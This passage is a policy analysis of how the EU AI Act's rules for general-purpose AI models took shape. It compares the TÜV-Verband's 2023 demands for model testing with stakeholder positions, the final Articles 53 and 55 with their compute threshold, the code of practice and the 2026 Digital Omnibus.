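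Industry groups also feared for European companies. DIGITALEUROPE and national industry associations wrote in their *Joint statement* (2023) that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75% by 2030. They supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency standards. They also cited a Commission estimate that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market under the AI Act. But that estimate applies to companies that sell products containing AI, and the joint statement left the rules for those companies in place. If a model maker tells such a company little about its model, complying may cost the company even more.

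Opposing the two-tier approach was also an odd way for governments to protect Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. Kohn and van Neerven note that the stricter duties would mainly have applied to the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. A European company could have grown into the upper tier, and Aleph Alpha had just secured funding commitments of $500 million. Still, a rule that starts with the largest models favours smaller competitors, whereas the joint paper would have exempted OpenAI along with Aleph Alpha.

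The German AI Association (2023) had both kinds of company among its members. In its statement of 30 November, it agreed with the three governments that the AI Act should focus on applications, and criticised classifying models by computing power. But it also said that companies like the recruitment firm, if they get too little documentation, have to pay for expensive workarounds and still carry a liability risk they cannot manage. Some will then avoid foundation models. Others will buy from the large developers that can afford to promise customers protection against legal claims, which strengthens the companies that Europe wanted to catch up with.

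The German AI Association therefore supported "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for model developers. This was close to Bühler's minimum, though the TÜV-Verband would have wanted a longer list. The German AI Association broadly supported the joint paper, but by the end of November it was asking for something firmer than the paper offered.

### Who else wanted binding rules

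Like the TÜV-Verband, the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities opposed taking foundation models out of the AI Act and relying on self-regulation, Table.Media reported on 30 November. The authorities argued that the resulting legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies, and they wanted the law to define requirements for everyone involved, including manufacturers. Bitkom, by contrast, had cited legal uncertainty to argue against detailed rules. The authorities' argument is more convincing for the recruitment firm, which has to comply with the AI Act anyway and needs to know what it can demand from its supplier.

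In October, before the joint paper, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wrote to the negotiators asking for specific rules for all generative AI, because ChatGPT and similar chatbots would hardly be regulated if the rules applied only to high-risk uses. This is a serious problem for the idea of regulating applications. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a lump in their neck is using OpenAI's product directly, without a hospital or software firm in between. The three governments could have replied that ChatGPT is a general-purpose system and that they wanted to regulate such systems, but they did not say what these systems would have to do. In *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023), BEUC also warned against applying strict rules only to very large companies, since consumers need protection whoever makes the product.

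AlgorithmWatch wanted developers and the companies that deploy their models to share responsibility, each for what it controls, such as the training data for developers and the use for deployers. This answers the complaint that developers cannot foresee every application, because it would not require them to. It is also a better basis for the TÜV-Verband's basic duties than anything in the association's own July paper. AI experts warned the German government in a letter of 28 November, which Bareis quotes, that dropping foundation models from the law would be seen as a "historic failure".

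Business was also divided. Table.Media reported that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation. But DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, called in a paper for a moderate approach that would neither release model developers from all responsibility nor overregulate them. It argued that the G7's voluntary code for AI developers should not replace transparency requirements, which had to apply to foundation models too.

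Bühler's statement is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch because the data protection authorities and BEUC, which do not sell certificates, also wanted binding rules for models. There is less support from these allies for testing by notified bodies, the part of the association's plan that would bring its members business. Neither BEUC nor AlgorithmWatch asked for such tests in these statements, and a transparency duty of the kind Bühler mentioned would not require them.

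Parliament rejected the joint paper at once, and a Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that it was "a declaration of war". But because three of the largest member states opposed statutory rules on foundation models, Table.Media expected no qualified majority for them in the Council. The Commission had already proposed a compromise on 19 November. It kept two tiers, initially using computing power to identify models with systemic risk, and required model cards from all providers. The Commission would also draw up codes of practice, which companies could follow to show that they complied with the law. Kohn and van Neerven found no mention of sanctions in the text, so it was still unclear whether anyone could enforce even Bühler's minimum.

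## The final rules for general-purpose AI compared with the association's demands

The last trilogue of 2023 began on 6 December and ended on the night of 8 December with a deal that included binding duties for model makers. The European Parliament announced that all general-purpose AI (GPAI) models would have to meet transparency requirements, and that models with systemic risk would face stricter rules, including evaluations and adversarial testing. Germany, France and Italy had failed to keep such duties out of the law. Bitkom (2023) complained the next day that the compromise went too far on generative AI and interfered deeply with the technology.

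After formal votes in Parliament and the Council, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its rules for GPAI models, in Chapter V, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act only partly meets the demands in the TÜV-Verband's July 2023 paper. It regulates models directly, sets stricter duties for the riskiest ones and includes some of the basic duties the association wanted for all models. But it does not classify models as high-risk or give notified bodies a role in testing them.

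### Duties for every model

Under Article 2 (reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)), the AI Act applies to any company that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI therefore has its own duties, whatever the recruitment firm does with OpenAI's model. The association had asked for this direct regulation.

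The law defines a GPAI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many applications. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as GPAI if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

Under Article 53, the provider of such a model has to:

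- write technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The basic duties for ordinary GPAI models are much lighter than those in Parliament's Article 28b, which the association had taken as the minimum. The final text drops the duties on risk reduction, data governance, performance, quality management and registration for these models. Article 53 requires providers to document their methods for detecting bias in the training data, for example, but not to fix the bias they find. The basic duties are much closer to the transparency minimum that Bühler named in November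 2023 than to the demands in the July paper.

In the final rules, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters does not have to write the technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 28b had no such exception.

The recruitment firm is still better off than it would have been under the joint paper. It has a legal claim to information from OpenAI, and under Article 89 it can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, if OpenAI breaks the rules. But the law's list of what providers must tell such firms, which covers the origin and selection of the training data, does not expressly include the results of bias tests, which may be what the firm needs most. The firm may therefore have to find out for itself how the model treats applicants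 with foreign names.

### Stricter duties for the most capable models

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attacks. Parliament had wanted some of these duties to apply to all models, not just the few with systemic risk.

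The law specifies how to identify these models, which the association's July paper did not. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has passed this threshold or will pass it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

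For most language models, one can estimate the figure by hand:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the 6.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about a twelfth of the threshold. Training a second model with 300 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens would take 6 × (300 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 2.16 × 10²⁵, about twice the threshold. These examples assume that neither model is open-source and that the Commission has made no special decision about them.

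| | 70 billion parameters | 300 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | Documentation, information for companies further down the chain, copyright policy, summary of training content | The same, plus evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Basic duties under the July plan | All of Article 28b | All of Article 28b |
| Extra duties under the July plan | All high-risk requirements if the model is "especially risky", and a test by a notified body if it is "highly critical" | The same, under the same conditions |

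The two columns are identical for the July plan because it had no threshold or other criterion. The association may well have expected the larger model to fall into the upper group, but it did not say so in its paper.

One weakness of the threshold is that a model's size does not measure its risk, as Bitkom and AlgorithmWatch both pointed out in 2023. Training computation isn't a good measure of size either. Training the first model on 24 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion would raise the estimate to just over 10²⁵, although the model would still have 70 billion parameters. The formula also covers only the main training run, whereas the law includes later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. A provider whose estimate is slightly below the threshold therefore can't be sure that its model falls below it under the law.

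The threshold has an advantage over tests of what a model can do, because a developer can calculate before training starts whether the model will exceed it. The law also lets the Commission change the figure and classify a model below it as carrying systemic risk, based on factors such as benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

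The classification criteria partly meet the association's demand to take full account of the risks from every field of use. But they count business users regardless of industry, so ten thousand hospitals would be treated the same as ten thousand advertising agencies.

### No high-risk class for models

The association wanted the riskiest models classed as high-risk. Parliament and the Council instead reserved that class for AI systems and created a separate one for models, so a model does not become high-risk however much computation is used to train it.

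This was probably the better solution, because many of the high-risk requirements depend on an intended purpose. Article 55 requires measures that a model maker can take without knowing its customers, such as testing whether the model helps people build weapons or break into computer networks.

The drawback is that systemic risk covers less than the high-risk requirements do. The term refers to large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. If a model ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, that may not count as a systemic risk, though it could affect a great many applicants. The law leaves the recruitment firm largely responsible for this problem, as Bitkom had wanted.

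### Three kinds of outside test

Under the association's plan, the maker of a highly critical model would have needed a certificate from a notified body before selling it. The AI Act has no comparable requirement for models. Outsiders can test a model in two other ways, which are easy to confuse with the association's plan.

Independent experts drew up a code of practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Providers can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, they must allow for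 the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

A TÜV company could do this work, but it would have to compete with universities and specialised firms, and it would need experts on subjects such as biological weapons. It would not issue a certificate, and the provider would decide about the release itself. Providers are free not to sign the code. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The code differs from the codes of conduct in the joint paper because the law imposes the duties whether or not a company signs it.

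The Commission orders the other outside test. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf and demand access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including the source code. The TÜV-Verband had asked for similar access in July 2023, but for notified bodies.

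These experts work for the Commission, so they don't have the conflict of interest that a tester hired by the provider would have. However, the Commission needs a reason to send them, and the model will often be in use by then. The code's evaluators assess the model earlier, but the provider picks them and no state has checked their competence. In that respect, the association's plan was stricter than the code.

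The association also failed to secure its wider demand that notified bodies test every high-risk system. Providers carry out an internal assessment for most of the sensitive uses, including recruitment, as the Commission had proposed in 2021.

### What the association said about the result

The association's view of the GPAI chapter is unclear, because no comment of its own on the December 2023 deal or the Council's May 2024 vote has been found. The association welcomed the AI Act the day before the Act entered into force and called for quick answers to open questions about implementation, according to *Artikel mit Schlagwort 'TÜV'*, a page of news summaries on a German data security site. That summary does not mention GPAI models.

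The association also sent papers on implementing the Act to members of the Bundestag in June and November 2024, and some of these papers to ministries. In its lobby register summary, under *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), it called for a high level of protection, especially for high-risk systems in areas such as medicine and transport, with an important role for notified bodies. It also wanted authorities to extend testing companies' existing designations to AI rather than require a second procedure. The summary doesn't mention GPAI models either.

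Bühler was clearer about the business side in late 2024, when he called for Germany to implement the Act quickly and develop a "standardised leading market for AI testing and certification", according to Börsen-Zeitung's *TÜV calls for swift implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany*. He presented a new survey in which 83% of respondents considered mandatory safety tests by independent testing organisations a prerequisite for safe and ethical AI products. Unlike the previous year's question about legal requirements, this one specified who should do the testing. But it was about products and applications, so it is not evidence that the public wanted TÜV companies to test GPT-4.

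### The Digital Omnibus

GPAI came up again when the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The association's entry in the lobby register, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), lists clear rules on "GPAI-Prüfungen" (GPAI tests or assessments) among its goals but does not specify what they should be. The association sent an 11-page statement to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and several ministries on 20 February 2026.

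It probably refers to a proposed change to Article 75. BSI (2026), a testing company outside the TÜV group that has its own notified body, described the plan in a position paper. The AI Office would become the only supervisor of certain AI systems based on GPAI models. If such a system was high-risk and needed an outside assessment, the Commission would assess it before it reached the market and could entrust the work to notified bodies.

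BSI saw a potentially important new role for testers, but found the proposal unclear. It asked whether notified bodies would do a full conformity assessment or only particular tests, how the Commission would choose them, and whether a good result would allow the provider to put the CE mark on its product. BSI, which would earn money from the work, wanted notified bodies to have a fixed part in supervising GPAI.

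Even a generous version of this plan would have fallen far short of the association's 2023 demand. The plan applied to AI systems, not the models inside them. It also excluded products already covered by EU product law, so it could matter only for biometric systems, such as a face recognition program that OpenAI built on its own model without following harmonised standards. ChatGPT would not normally need such an assessment.

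Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026. Recital 35 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Commission responsible for these assessments but leaves open whether it does them itself or hands them to a notified body.

On designation, the association got more of what it had asked for in 2024. Testing companies can use a single application where the relevant product law provides for one. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies that already work under product laws can also assess high-risk AI without a separate designation under the AI Act, under certain conditions.

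In public, the association campaigned on AI in high-risk products instead. On 11 March 2026 it signed the open letter *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026) with AlgorithmWatch, the testing company DEKRA, the TÜV AI.Lab and others. The signatories opposed plans to take these products out of the direct scope of the AI Act and regulate their AI through separate laws for each kind of product. Most of those laws, such as the ones for toys and radio equipment, contained no specific requirements for AI, and the signatories doubted that legislators would add them in time. The letter does not mention GPAI models. The association repeated the warning at the Hannover Messe trade fair, as Kloepfel Consulting's *Implement AI Act swiftly* (2026) reports. High-risk products are the traditional business of the association's members, and the AI Act already gives notified bodies a part in assessing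 many of them, so the members had more to lose here than in the rules for models.

The campaign at least partly succeeded. Medical devices remain directly within the Act's scope, though the Commission can limit individual requirements where product law offers equivalent protection.

### The rules in December 2026

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The recruitment firm now has until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. The European Union said it postponed the duties partly because standards were late and member states were slow to set up conformity assessment. The German AI Association was right to doubt the two-year timetable, and the delay also counts against the TÜV-Verband's plan to have standards for models written during a transition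 period.

As a result, the law binds OpenAI more than two years before it binds the recruitment firm. In November 2023, by contrast, the three governments had wanted firm rules for applications and a code for models.

The Commission has had its full powers over GPAI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

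The Omnibus left the Commission in sole charge of GPAI models and extended its responsibility to many of the systems that companies build on their own models. ChatGPT and the model behind it therefore have the same supervisor, while a national authority will normally supervise the recruitment tool. This gives the AI Office a lot of work. BSI wrote in early 2026 that the office was still becoming fully operational, and argued that notified bodies should therefore be involved. Parliament and the Council instead told the Commission, in recital 29 of the Omnibus, to give the office enough money and permanent technical staff.
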